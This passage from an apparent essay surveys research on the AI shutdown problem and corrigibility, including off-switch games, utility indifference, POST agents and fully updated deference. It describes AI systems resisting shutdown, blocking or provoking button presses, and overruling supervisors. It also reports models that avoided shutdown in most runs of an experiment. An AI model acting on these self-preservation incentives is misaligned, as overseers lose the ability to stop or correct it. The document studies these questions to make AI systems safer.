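The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of waiting leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a shutdown. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the term μE[π] equals −|μ| times the probability of permission.

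The robot would lose |μ| Pr(C) if the overrides came at random, but it gains σ²E[π′] because they depend on U. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. For the noisily rational person, E[π′] equals βE[π(1 − π)], which is small if β is small or if the person nearly always makes the same choice.

A Gaussian belief with μ = 10 and σ = 30 is close to Rob's original one. The formula then gives:

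| Person's β | Chance of error when 20 is at stake | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\| Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 7.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 2.2 | 4.8 | −2.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

The robot waits for the person in the first two rows and bypasses the person in the last two. If μ were 0, random overrides would not lower the expected reward, and the robot would wait for anyone who did better than chance.

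Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every negative Δ as a failure. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls the Gaussian belief and the noisily rational person unrealistic assumptions. It also objects that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, because it models the person as an irrational player. The formula for Δ does need the Gaussian belief, but the condition that a shutdown must push the robot's estimate below zero needs neither assumption. To check that condition, a designer still needs an accurate model of how people use the switch.

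### Waiting and listening

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their first theorem to a standard result about information. I. J. Good proved a version of this result in 1967, showing that an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Neth shows that the comparison fails once the person can err, because a robot that waits in the off-switch game has to accept the person's choice, whereas an agent that looks at evidence can still choose any of its options afterwards.

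Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time in the case where Rob is 90% sure. Waiting and obeying her answer is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob therefore loses nothing by hearing her answer if it can ignore it, but an off switch is useful only if the robot can't ignore it.

Neth draws a broader objection from this. The off-switch game was appealing because an uncertain robot would let people stop it, so designers wouldn't need to write the right reward. But if people sometimes err, whether the robot waits depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward. One reply is that a robot with good reasons for confidence ought to overrule a mistaken refusal. Neth agrees if the robot's prior is reasonable, but with a strange prior the same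 reasoning can go badly wrong. In his example, adapted from Russell, a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, although the plan permanently turns the sky orange.

The theorem still holds under its assumption that the person never errs, but the objection limits what a designer can infer from it. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait, but the designer has to weigh the strength of that reason against the person's error rate, and estimates of both could be wrong.

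The robot also has to maximise expected reward. Neth notes that some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and that agents following them sometimes prefer not to receive evidence because it might mislead them. A strict worst-case planner, like the cautious robots in the lava experiments, has a different problem. If a hotel is worth −40 and Alice accepts it by mistake 10% of the time, waiting has an expected value of −4. Switching off is always worth 0, so a robot that compares worst cases over U would switch itself off and never propose a hotel.

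### The cost of too much uncertainty

σ² multiplies the benefit of waiting, so a designer might want to make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the loss this would cause. They assumed that customers' values of U follow a Gaussian distribution and that each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of their own U. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat these estimates as noisier than they are.

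The robot was most useful to customers when the spread of its belief matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. As the spread widened further, the robot's incentive to wait kept growing, but its average value to customers fell, and it fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Part of the loss comes from waiting for unreliable people. Suppose the correct belief about a hotel's value runs from −10 to 90 and Alice is wrong 5% of the time. Booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 38.45, so Rob should book. If the designer stretches Rob's belief to run from −60 to 140, the mean is still 40, but Rob calculates that waiting is worth 46.1, so it waits and loses 1.55 on average compared with booking.

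Having several actions to choose from creates another loss, which even a perfectly reliable person can't prevent. Suppose Alice's request implies that one hotel is worth 50 to her and another 10. If Rob dismisses her request as noise, it may be equally likely to propose either. She would accept either, because both are better than no hotel, so Rob earns 30 on average when it could have earned 50. Alice can refuse a harmful booking, but that doesn't help Rob find the better hotel.

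## The second view: a shutdown command should be obeyed whatever the robot believes

A robot in the off-switch game lets a person stop it because it expects the person's decision to improve the outcome. That expectation depends on its prior, its set of possible rewards and its model of the person, and a mistake in any of them can remove its reason to obey. People are most likely to try to shut the robot down when they suspect such a mistake. On the second view, the switch therefore has to work even if everything else in the design is wrong.

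In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that making a robot uncertain about its reward doesn't solve the problem. They imagine a robot that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. Its programmers think they can always correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The robot would learn from them, for instance, whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist if they tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it can revise its beliefs about what satisfies people but not the programmers' assumption that satisfaction is what they want.

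In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot's response to a shutdown command depends on its whole belief about the reward. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a belief covering everything that could matter is intractable to compute. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the assistance game.) Engineers will have to approximate it, and any approximation may contain a bug. A module that only watches for a shutdown command and then overrides the robot's actions could be small enough for engineers to verify.

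### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. At the least, it should:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

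To make the problem precise, they reduced it to a single button. The robot's reward should make it shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The robot should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Apart from this, it should pursue its ordinary task. None of these conditions depends on what the robot believes about θ.

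Soares and colleagues reject trying to meet these requirements by adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. The robot would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways of doing so that the penalties didn't cover. They wanted a robot with no such incentive.

### Making the robot indifferent to the button

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing an errand and 0 for shutting down, and a person will press the shutdown button with probability 0.4. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it can block the button for a penalty of 1, it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so, so it blocks the button. Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 would instead give the robot a reason to provoke someone into pressing the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously.

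Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it, so that it has no reason to seize the detonator. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea. If nobody presses the button, the robot receives its task reward. If somebody does, it receives its shutdown reward plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[task reward | no press, a] − E[shutdown reward | press, a]

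The correction makes the two cases equally valuable in expectation. In the example with a shutdown reward of 0, the correction is 10 if the robot carries on and 9 if it blocks the button. Carrying on is therefore worth 10 and blocking is worth 9, so the robot leaves the button alone. When someone presses it, the robot shuts down, because its next action can no longer change the correction.

But the same correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the robot is writing software for building machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would lower the task reward by 0.01. Without that feature, a shutdown might leave cranes swinging and lower the shutdown reward by 1,000. The correction would rise to cancel the 1,000, so the robot would leave the feature out to avoid losing the 0.01.

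The second failure is that the robot can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button is left unpressed only after heads. The expected task reward given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the robot the same amount after tails, so building the arm raises its expected reward to 10. A robot that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after bad luck so that people would press it.

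Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the second failure. They found the first failure harder to fix, because the compensation that makes the robot indifferent to shutdown also makes it careless about what happens afterward.

### A robot with a sign error

Carey tested whether a robot that learns θ would obey if its programmers had made a mistake. The robot chooses between a safe route and a risky one, and θ, which only the person knows, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The intended formula values the risky route at 2 − 52θ. With probability 0.1, the robot has the faulty formula 2 + 52θ instead.

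| | Safe route | Risky route, intended formula | Risky route, faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The person tells the robot which route to take, and the robot treats this as evidence about θ. With the right formula, it learns to avoid the risky route when θ is 1. With the faulty formula, the risky route looks better to the robot whatever θ is, so nothing the person says can change its choice. The probability that the formula is faulty and θ is 1 is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The outcome is then worth −50 to the person, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even with the best possible orders, the other cases contribute only 1.45, for a total of −1.05.

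Adding an off switch partway along the risky route doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Shutting down is worth 0 and, under the faulty formula, continuing is worth at least 2, so the robot continues. The theorems from the off-switch game don't apply, because they assume the robot has the correct posterior.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to shut down when told to. The person can order the safe route every time and press the switch if the robot takes the risky one. A robot with the right formula then earns 1 and a faulty robot earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. A person who allows the risky route when θ is 0 could get 1.45.

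Carey's games show that a single wrong sign can make the robot's learning fail and remove its reason to obey, and that a rule bypassing its judgement can prevent the loss. They don't show how often programmers make such mistakes, because Carey chose the probabilities and the size of the loss.

### Why the simple designs fail

Hard-coding obedience controls what the robot does after it receives the command, but the robot still uses its faulty formula to plan everything before that. In another game, Carey added a path around the place where the person could use the switch. The robot took the path because it knew it would have to obey an order to stop, even a mistaken one, and the loss of 2.5 returned.

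Carey next gave the robot a bonus of 100 for shutting down. The faulty robot no longer avoided the switch, but the correct robot also went to the switch and turned itself off, so the expected value was zero. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends a related design, in which an AI that worked out how to escape control would shut down instead of harming people. Designers then have to prevent the AI from shutting down too early or manipulating people into turning it off.

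A simple form of indifference gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing from the switch. Small differences in reward then determine whether the person can stop it. If going around the switch lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, the robot goes past the switch, where the person can stop it. If going around raises its reward by 0.01, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids the switch. Carey notes that an exactly indifferent robot has no defined choice. If the person broke every tie, the robot would defer whenever its actions affected the chance of a shutdown, so it would lose most of its autonomy.

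### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five separate scores and weights the safety scores heavily enough to outweigh the task. The example weights in this table satisfy the conditions of the proof for a task reward between −1 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing an action and waiting for permission; −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off | 7 |
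| Switch access | 0 if the switch stays as likely to work; otherwise a penalty of up to 1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true; otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 0 if the robot's ability to pursue various other goals stays the same; otherwise a penalty of 1 | 3 |
| Task | The ordinary reward | 1 |

Waiting doesn't affect the switch, so a robot that waits gets a total of at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. A robot that acts alone or shuts itself off gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The robot therefore always waits, however confident it is about the task and however often the person errs. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by contrast, designers have to trade deference against the reward an assistant could earn by avoiding shutdown.

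Nayebi's theorem proves that the robot proposes its action and waits. It assumes, as rules of the game, that the robot then shuts down if the person says no and that waiting leaves the switch intact. The robot also asks before every action, which a household robot could hardly do.

A second theorem covers imperfectly learned scores. The probability that the robot acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible grows at most in proportion to the errors in its scores and its planning. The abstract describes the learning error as mean-squared, but the proof requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A robot whose deference score is accurate on average but badly wrong in one rare emergency doesn't meet this condition.

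The guarantee is weaker over many steps, because a robot might break a rule now to earn more later. To prevent this, each safety margin must exceed the maximum total value of all later scores. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if the discount factor γ is below a threshold of at most 1/3, and otherwise suggests clipping the rewards. But the proof's conditions require a smaller γ. The reversibility weight must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and the three weights ranked above it are larger. This is possible only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9, which would make the robot care very little about anything beyond its next step.

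### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why indifference is fragile. If a robot can rank every pair of trajectories and values an early shutdown exactly as much as a late one, the slightest improvement to either makes the robot prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. Under a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent ranks many pairs of trajectories of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

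He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No numerical reward can represent this pattern, because both kinds of mint would need the same reward as pistachio, and so the same reward as each other. A POST agent shows a stronger version of this pattern, because no improvement, however large, makes it prefer one length to another.

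With some other conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected reward while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose a robot whose only goal is to make paperclips will run for either two hours or five, with equal probability, before someone shuts it down. If it works normally, it makes four clips in two hours or ten in five. If it first spends half an hour blocking the switch, it makes one fewer clip at either length but is sure to run for five hours. A robot that maximises the expected number of clips blocks the switch, because it expects nine clips from doing so and seven from working normally. A POST agent compares the two options at each length and works normally, because that makes four clips rather than three in two hours, and ten rather than nine in five.

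This agent has the wrong goal but still doesn't fight for more time. Thornley sees this as the proposal's main advantage, because training doesn't have to instil people's complicated preferences. A standard objection is that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps, which would give the agent a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it.

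Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developed a reward for training such agents. The reward falls when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. Because the agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing lengths at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, studying both reinforcement learning agents and language models. In small grid worlds, their agents scored close to the maximum both for choosing lengths evenly and for collecting coins within each length.

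The second score leaves out the coins an agent loses by stopping early. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a grid where an agent has two steps, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time, even if it could collect a thousand more coins in the longer run. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge it.

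Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to protect the switch itself. Thornley compares the agent to one that is certain it can't affect the chance of being shut down. Such an agent has no reason to spend effort maintaining its switch, or to leave the switch's parts alone if they were useful. In Carey's last game, where the robot earned a little extra by avoiding the switch, neutrality alone would not stop it from doing so.

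### When obedience does harm

A robot that always stops will also stop for a vandal, someone who leans on the button by accident, or the toddler in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' self-driving car. Asking permission doesn't protect against a careless supervisor either. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2, being off is worth −1, and the supervisor approves everything. The robot satisfies the corrigibility conditions for a single decision, but the person still gets −2. Nayebi's proof that the person benefits on average requires that the supervisor always shuts the robot down when that is better, and that being off does no harm on average.

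Carey's game can be used to estimate when obedience is worth the cost. Suppose the person misuses the switch with probability p, either pressing it on a good run or failing to press it on a bad one. Let the robot have the faulty formula with probability q. To favour the first view, assume that a robot without hard-coded obedience never loses a good run to a mistaken press. Hard-coding then saves 50 when a faulty robot meets θ = 1 and the person presses the switch, but loses 2 when the person wrongly stops a good run. The net gain is

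25q(1 − p) − p

With Carey's q of 0.1, obedience is better unless the person misuses the switch more than 71% of the time. If only one robot in a thousand is faulty, the limit falls to 2.4%. Which view is right therefore depends partly on how often robots' models are wrong and how often people misuse the switch.

Thorstad doubts that the faulty cases deserve so much weight. When he asks his dog to drop something it would otherwise have eaten, it does. Similarly, a robot that would rather stay on may prefer to shut down once someone asks, because the request is a sign that continuing could be catastrophic. Thorstad accepts that robots, like his dog, won't always do what people want, but he thinks it is a long way from there to a robot that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

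This is a fair reply to arguments that assume the robot doesn't care what people want, but it doesn't answer Carey's argument. Carey's robot is trying to maximise the person's reward but has the wrong formula for that reward, so an emphatic warning would have no more effect on it than a quiet one.

The rule to shut down can also be wrong. Soares and colleagues consider a robot that is ordered to shut down while constructing a building. If it drops the controls of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. A designer has to decide in advance what counts as a safe shutdown, which again requires a judgement about what people want.

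The wording of instructions also affects whether language models allow themselves to be shut down. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and others in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that some of the disobedience came from unclear instructions.

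### Obeying a stop and learning from it

A robot can obey a shutdown command and still use it as evidence. It shuts down because of the rule, and when someone turns it back on, it updates its belief about the reward using the usual likelihood.

In the rug example, suppose the robot is 99% sure that the person doesn't mind the rug and assigns a 1% probability to the severe penalty of 6. After one shutdown, that probability rises to 7.7%, but crossing still looks worth 1.54. A robot that relied only on its belief would carry on, but the obedient robot stops. It tries again another day and is told to stop again, which it does. The second shutdown raises the probability to 41% and makes crossing worth −0.44, so from then on the robot waits without being told.

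This works because the robot's hypotheses include the right one. Carey's faulty robot would obey every stop order but learn nothing from it. Under its formula, continuing is best for either value of θ, so it would treat each order as a mistake that the person is equally likely to make in both cases. The person would therefore have to stop it every time.

A robot could look for this kind of error by checking how well it predicts people's orders. Carey describes a proposal by Milli and others in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying permanently if its predictions are poor. He objects that the same error can affect the check. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It would predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the test and then perform the bad action forever.

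Guaranteed obedience may also change why people stop the robot. If they know it will always halt, they may switch it off to clean under it or have some quiet, and a robot that treats every shutdown as a complaint will draw the wrong conclusions about what they want. The designer can account for these reasons in the likelihood, which makes every shutdown weaker evidence, or give people a separate way to say what they want. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person's message to the robot contains both their preferences over its possible acts and a separate shutdown instruction.

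It is harder to control what the robot does before anyone presses the switch, since a robot that expects to obey a shutdown command may prevent the command from reaching it. Carey thinks an assistance game could accommodate a small, verified override together with a slight incentive to keep the override working. He leaves open how to give that incentive to a robot whose reward is wrong.

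## Does a robot that learns keep deferring?

The off-switch game covers a single decision. A robot in someone's home would make thousands, and every order, correction or shutdown would narrow its belief about θ. The robot has reason to wait for a person because it is uncertain about θ, so it has less reason to wait as it learns.

In the original hotel example, Rob believed that a booking was worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, and preferred to wait for her approval unless she chose wrongly more than about 31% of the time. Suppose Rob gets to know her tastes and the range shrinks to −4 to 24. The average is still 10, so booking at once is still worth 10. But now only one booking in seven would be bad, and a bad one costs just 2 on average, while a good one is worth 12. If Alice chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth

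(6/7)(12)(1 − p) + (1/7)(−2)p ≈ 10.29 − 10.57p

This exceeds 10 only if p is below 2.7%. The table shows the steps in between. The average value is 10 in every row.

| Rob's belief about the booking | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which Rob waits |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 − 26p | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 13.33 − 16.67p | 20% |
| −10 to 30 | 11.25 − 12.5p | 10% |
| −4 to 24 | 10.29 − 10.57p | 2.7% |
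| 0 to 20 | 10 − 10p | 0 |

Alice is the same in every row. If she errs 5% of the time, Rob defers to her in the first three rows but not in the fourth. In the last row, Rob is sure the booking can't hurt her, so it would regard any refusal as a mistake.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised an objection to assistance games that they call "fully updated deference". Once the robot has learned all it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from a command to shut down, so it no longer has a reason to defer.

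The objection also applies before the robot has finished learning. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that considers three hypotheses equally probable: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to the off switch. It concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, which leaves two hypotheses.

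Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Guessing between them is then worth 0.5 on average, and so is making half of each. If the AI lets itself be switched off, people will make things themselves, including some of what they want. Shutting down is better than guessing if what they make is worth more than 0.5. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses left, it would only have to be worth more than 0.001, which is why uncertainty seems to make shutdown so attractive.

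But the AI can also keep the programmer away from the switch, find out which product people want, and then make it. This is worth 1, minus the value lost to the delay. Adding hypotheses makes guessing worse but barely changes the value of this option. An AI that expects to learn later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

In the original game, the robot can find out about U only by waiting for the person's decision. Suppose Rob, with its original belief, could instead read Alice's old hotel reviews and learn exactly what the booking is worth to her. If the effort of reading reduces the value by c, reading and then deciding is worth 18 − c, whereas waiting is worth 18 − 26p, where p is Alice's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, Rob prefers the reviews if c is less than 1.3. Reading reviews is harmless in itself, but once Rob has the same information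 from another source, Alice's veto adds only the chance that she makes a mistake.

### If the belief is right, and if it is wrong

One reply is that a correct and fully informed belief would make all this harmless. If the robot knows θ, it overrules people only when they are mistaken about their own interests, like the self-driving car that ignores a toddler's commands. People would also keep some influence, because the robot can know θ without knowing U. If a person has seen broken glass on the floor that the robot missed, their command to stop still gives it new information.

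The reply is that the robot may be confident in a wrong belief. In a dialogue in the same post, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and no longer needs people. It has learned everything it was built to learn, but its goal of making paperclips was never open to revision. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the hypotheses in the prior. If none of them is right, more evidence usually makes the robot more confident in a wrong one.

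In the hotel example, overriding Alice risks a large loss for a small gain. Rob believes the booking is worth between −4 and 24, and Alice errs 5% of the time. If Rob's belief is sound, overriding her gains an average of 0.24 more than waiting for her decision. If the belief is wrong and the booking is really worth −30, booking loses 30, while waiting loses only 1.5 on average because Alice refuses 95% of the time. A designer who thinks there is even a 1% chance of such an error should want Rob to wait.

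The designer could put this 1% into Rob's prior, as a hypothesis that the model is wrong and the booking is worth −30. Rob would then wait. But Rob will update this hypothesis like any other, so it needs a likelihood. Suppose Rob's main model gives Alice's next order a probability of 0.9, and the vaguer hypothesis gives it 0.5. After that order the 1% falls to 0.56%, which is too low to keep Rob waiting. After ten such orders it is 0.003%. Ordinary requests that don't reveal the error therefore make Rob more confident that the model has no error.

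Stuart Russell, whose centre at Berkeley developed the assistance game, answered the objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten relays. He said the AI would still let itself be switched off for the original reasons, and that the argument has to be followed in Bayesian terms, starting from a weak prior that gradually converges. He also thought there had been more progress than the objection implied, because finding a rule for learning what people want is much more tractable than writing down what they want, just as writing a square-root algorithm is easier than finding the root of a trillion-digit number in your head.

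Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly simpler than a full description of human preferences, but denied that this helps with shutdown. An AI that learns the wrong goal by studying people has the same incentives as one that got that goal any other way. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to shut down, but the AI still wouldn't allow people to do so.

I think Yudkowsky is right about the incentive, as the narrowing range shows. A weak prior delays the problem, and gradual convergence gives people time to notice a mistake, but neither protects them after the robot's belief has converged. How much that matters depends on how likely the robot is to converge on something wrong.

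### A robot that decides which orders to follow

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. In each round, the robot faces a new set of actions and the person orders it to take one. The robot can obey or take a different action. Rewards are linear in the features, and the person is noisily rational. What the robot does in one round doesn't affect the next, so it never has to experiment.

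A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects over following orders. The best possible robot takes the action with the highest reward under its posterior mean for θ. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when it expects to do better.

This robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person's latest order is the best action under every θ that remains possible, so it is also the best action under the average θ. With anyone else, a robot that eventually learns θ ends up following only the orders that are optimal. If β is 0.5 and two actions differ in reward by 1, the person orders the worse one 38% of the time, and a fully informed robot disobeys those orders. The robot eventually gains more from disobeying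 a less rational person, but it takes longer to learn θ because that person's orders are noisier evidence.

The theorem describes a fully updated robot that has stopped deferring and is doing good. It assumes the robot has the right features and the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues dropped these assumptions in simulations with ten actions, ten features, randomly drawn rewards and a β of 0.5. Their robot acted on the single θ that made the orders most probable.

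When the robot had the correct features, its autonomy advantage rose towards the maximum while its obedience fell. Unnecessary features made it more obedient, and it still outperformed a blindly obedient robot. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and in some cases it earned less reward than it would have by following every order.

The robot can follow an order only if some θ it considers possible makes that order the best action. Suppose it knows about just one feature and has ten actions to choose from. Only the actions with the most and the least of that feature can be best, so the robot treats an order for any of the other eight as a mistake. Each extra feature lets it make sense of more orders. Designers who aren't sure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

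A robot that acts on the most probable θ has some advantages here over a Bayesian robot, which keeps a full belief over θ. It follows the person's first order whenever any θ could justify it, whereas a Bayesian robot with a strong prior might refuse. It also makes the same choices if it has the wrong β, because doubling β and halving θ leaves the probability of every order unchanged, and halving θ doesn't change which action is best. A Bayesian robot with the wrong β weighs orders too heavily or too lightly against its prior.

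Milli and colleagues used the result about first orders to build a test of whether the robot should trust its own model:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts using its own judgement. Otherwise it keeps obeying for good.

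In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were missing. The trial period is a hard-coded rule, so adding a small part of the second view makes the first view safer.

Carey's objection, that the error the test is meant to catch can also corrupt the test, applies to the room with the rug too. Suppose the robot counts steps but has no feature for rugs. The person orders the long route in the occasional room with a rug and the short route everywhere else. Each order makes sense to the robot on its own, since some people might like long walks and others short ones, so the robot passes the test. It then concludes from the majority of orders that this person likes short walks, and crosses the rug whenever they tell it to go round. The test catches a missing feature only when the gap makes orders look bad under every possible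 θ. A robot that passes also never takes the test again, however much its surroundings change.

### Other kinds of human error

Wängberg and colleagues objected to the off-switch game's assumptions of a Gaussian belief and a noisily rational person, and set out to allow any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They model a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has exactly the opposite preferences, and they reduce the robot's choice to five numbers. These are the probability that U is at least 0, the average of U when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. The robot acts without waiting if it expects the good lost through wrong refusals to exceed the harm prevented by right ones.

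As Rob learns and grows more confident, he keeps deferring longer to a careless supervisor who approves bad bookings than to a cautious one who refuses good ones. When his belief runs from −4 to 24, booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Alice never refuses a good booking but approves half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 10.14 and Rob waits. If she catches every bad booking but refuses 3% of the good ones, waiting is worth 9.98 and Rob books without her.

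The five numbers are less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim, because they don't capture how the person's errors vary with the stakes. Suppose Alice refuses every booking worth less than 1. She then turns down one in 24 good bookings, all of them nearly worthless, and waiting is actually worth 10.27. The formula values each of those refused bookings at 12, the average for good bookings, so it puts waiting at 9.86. If Rob relied on the formula, it would book when waiting is better.

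### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows exactly what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues let the person and the robot have different information about the world, and the robot is no longer guaranteed to wait for a perfectly rational person.

In a small example of this, Rob knows whether a hotel is on the beach or beside a conference centre, and Alice knows whether she is travelling for a holiday or for work. All four combinations are equally likely, and Rob's request for approval can state only the price.

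| | Holiday | Work trip |
|---|---|---|
| Beach hotel | 10 | −2 |
| Conference hotel | −10 | 8 |

The pair does best if Rob books beach hotels at once and asks only about conference hotels. Alice knows the plan, so she takes any request to mean a conference hotel and approves it if she is travelling for work. This plan earns 4 on average. If Rob asked about both kinds, Alice couldn't tell them apart, and her best response would earn 1.5.

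Alice makes no mistakes here given what she knows, but Rob still bypasses her. She would have stopped half of the beach bookings. Letting Rob name the hotel in the request solves the problem in this case, because asking every time then earns 4.5. But a robot that plans far ahead or reads thousands of documents may not be able to fit what it knows into a request.

### Learning from the person's choices

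In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that a person who sometimes minimises her own utility is unrealistic, and that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' game never learns. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person first sends the robot a message listing her choices between pairs of options, and the robot fits a statistical model to these choices. It can then replace the status quo with something new, keep the status quo or let her decide.

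The results match those of the original game: uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a person who sometimes errs, but it isn't sufficient.

Their formula shows the effect of learning directly. Let m be the improvement the robot expects from the change, s the standard deviation of its belief about that improvement, and n the standard deviation of the noise in the person's judgement. With q = √(s² + n²), and with Φ and φ here standing for the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard Gaussian, waiting is worth

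mΦ(m/q) + (s²/q)φ(m/q)

more than the status quo. Let m and n both be 10. If s is 30, waiting is worth 17.0 and acting is worth 10, so the robot waits. If further choices from the same person bring s down to 10 and leave m where it was, waiting is worth 9.8 and the robot acts. The messages that teach the robot what she wants also reduce her say.

Interrupting people has a downside, which makes the condition for deferring stricter. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain never asks, even when the person is infallible. In the hotel example with a perfect Alice, Rob gains 8 by asking when it believes the value lies between −40 and 60, but only 0.29 when the range is −4 to 24. In the second case, slight annoyance at being asked would be enough to stop Rob from asking. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalise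 the robot for sending messages.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never let the person decide. Three robots with approximate beliefs sometimes did and differed little from each other.

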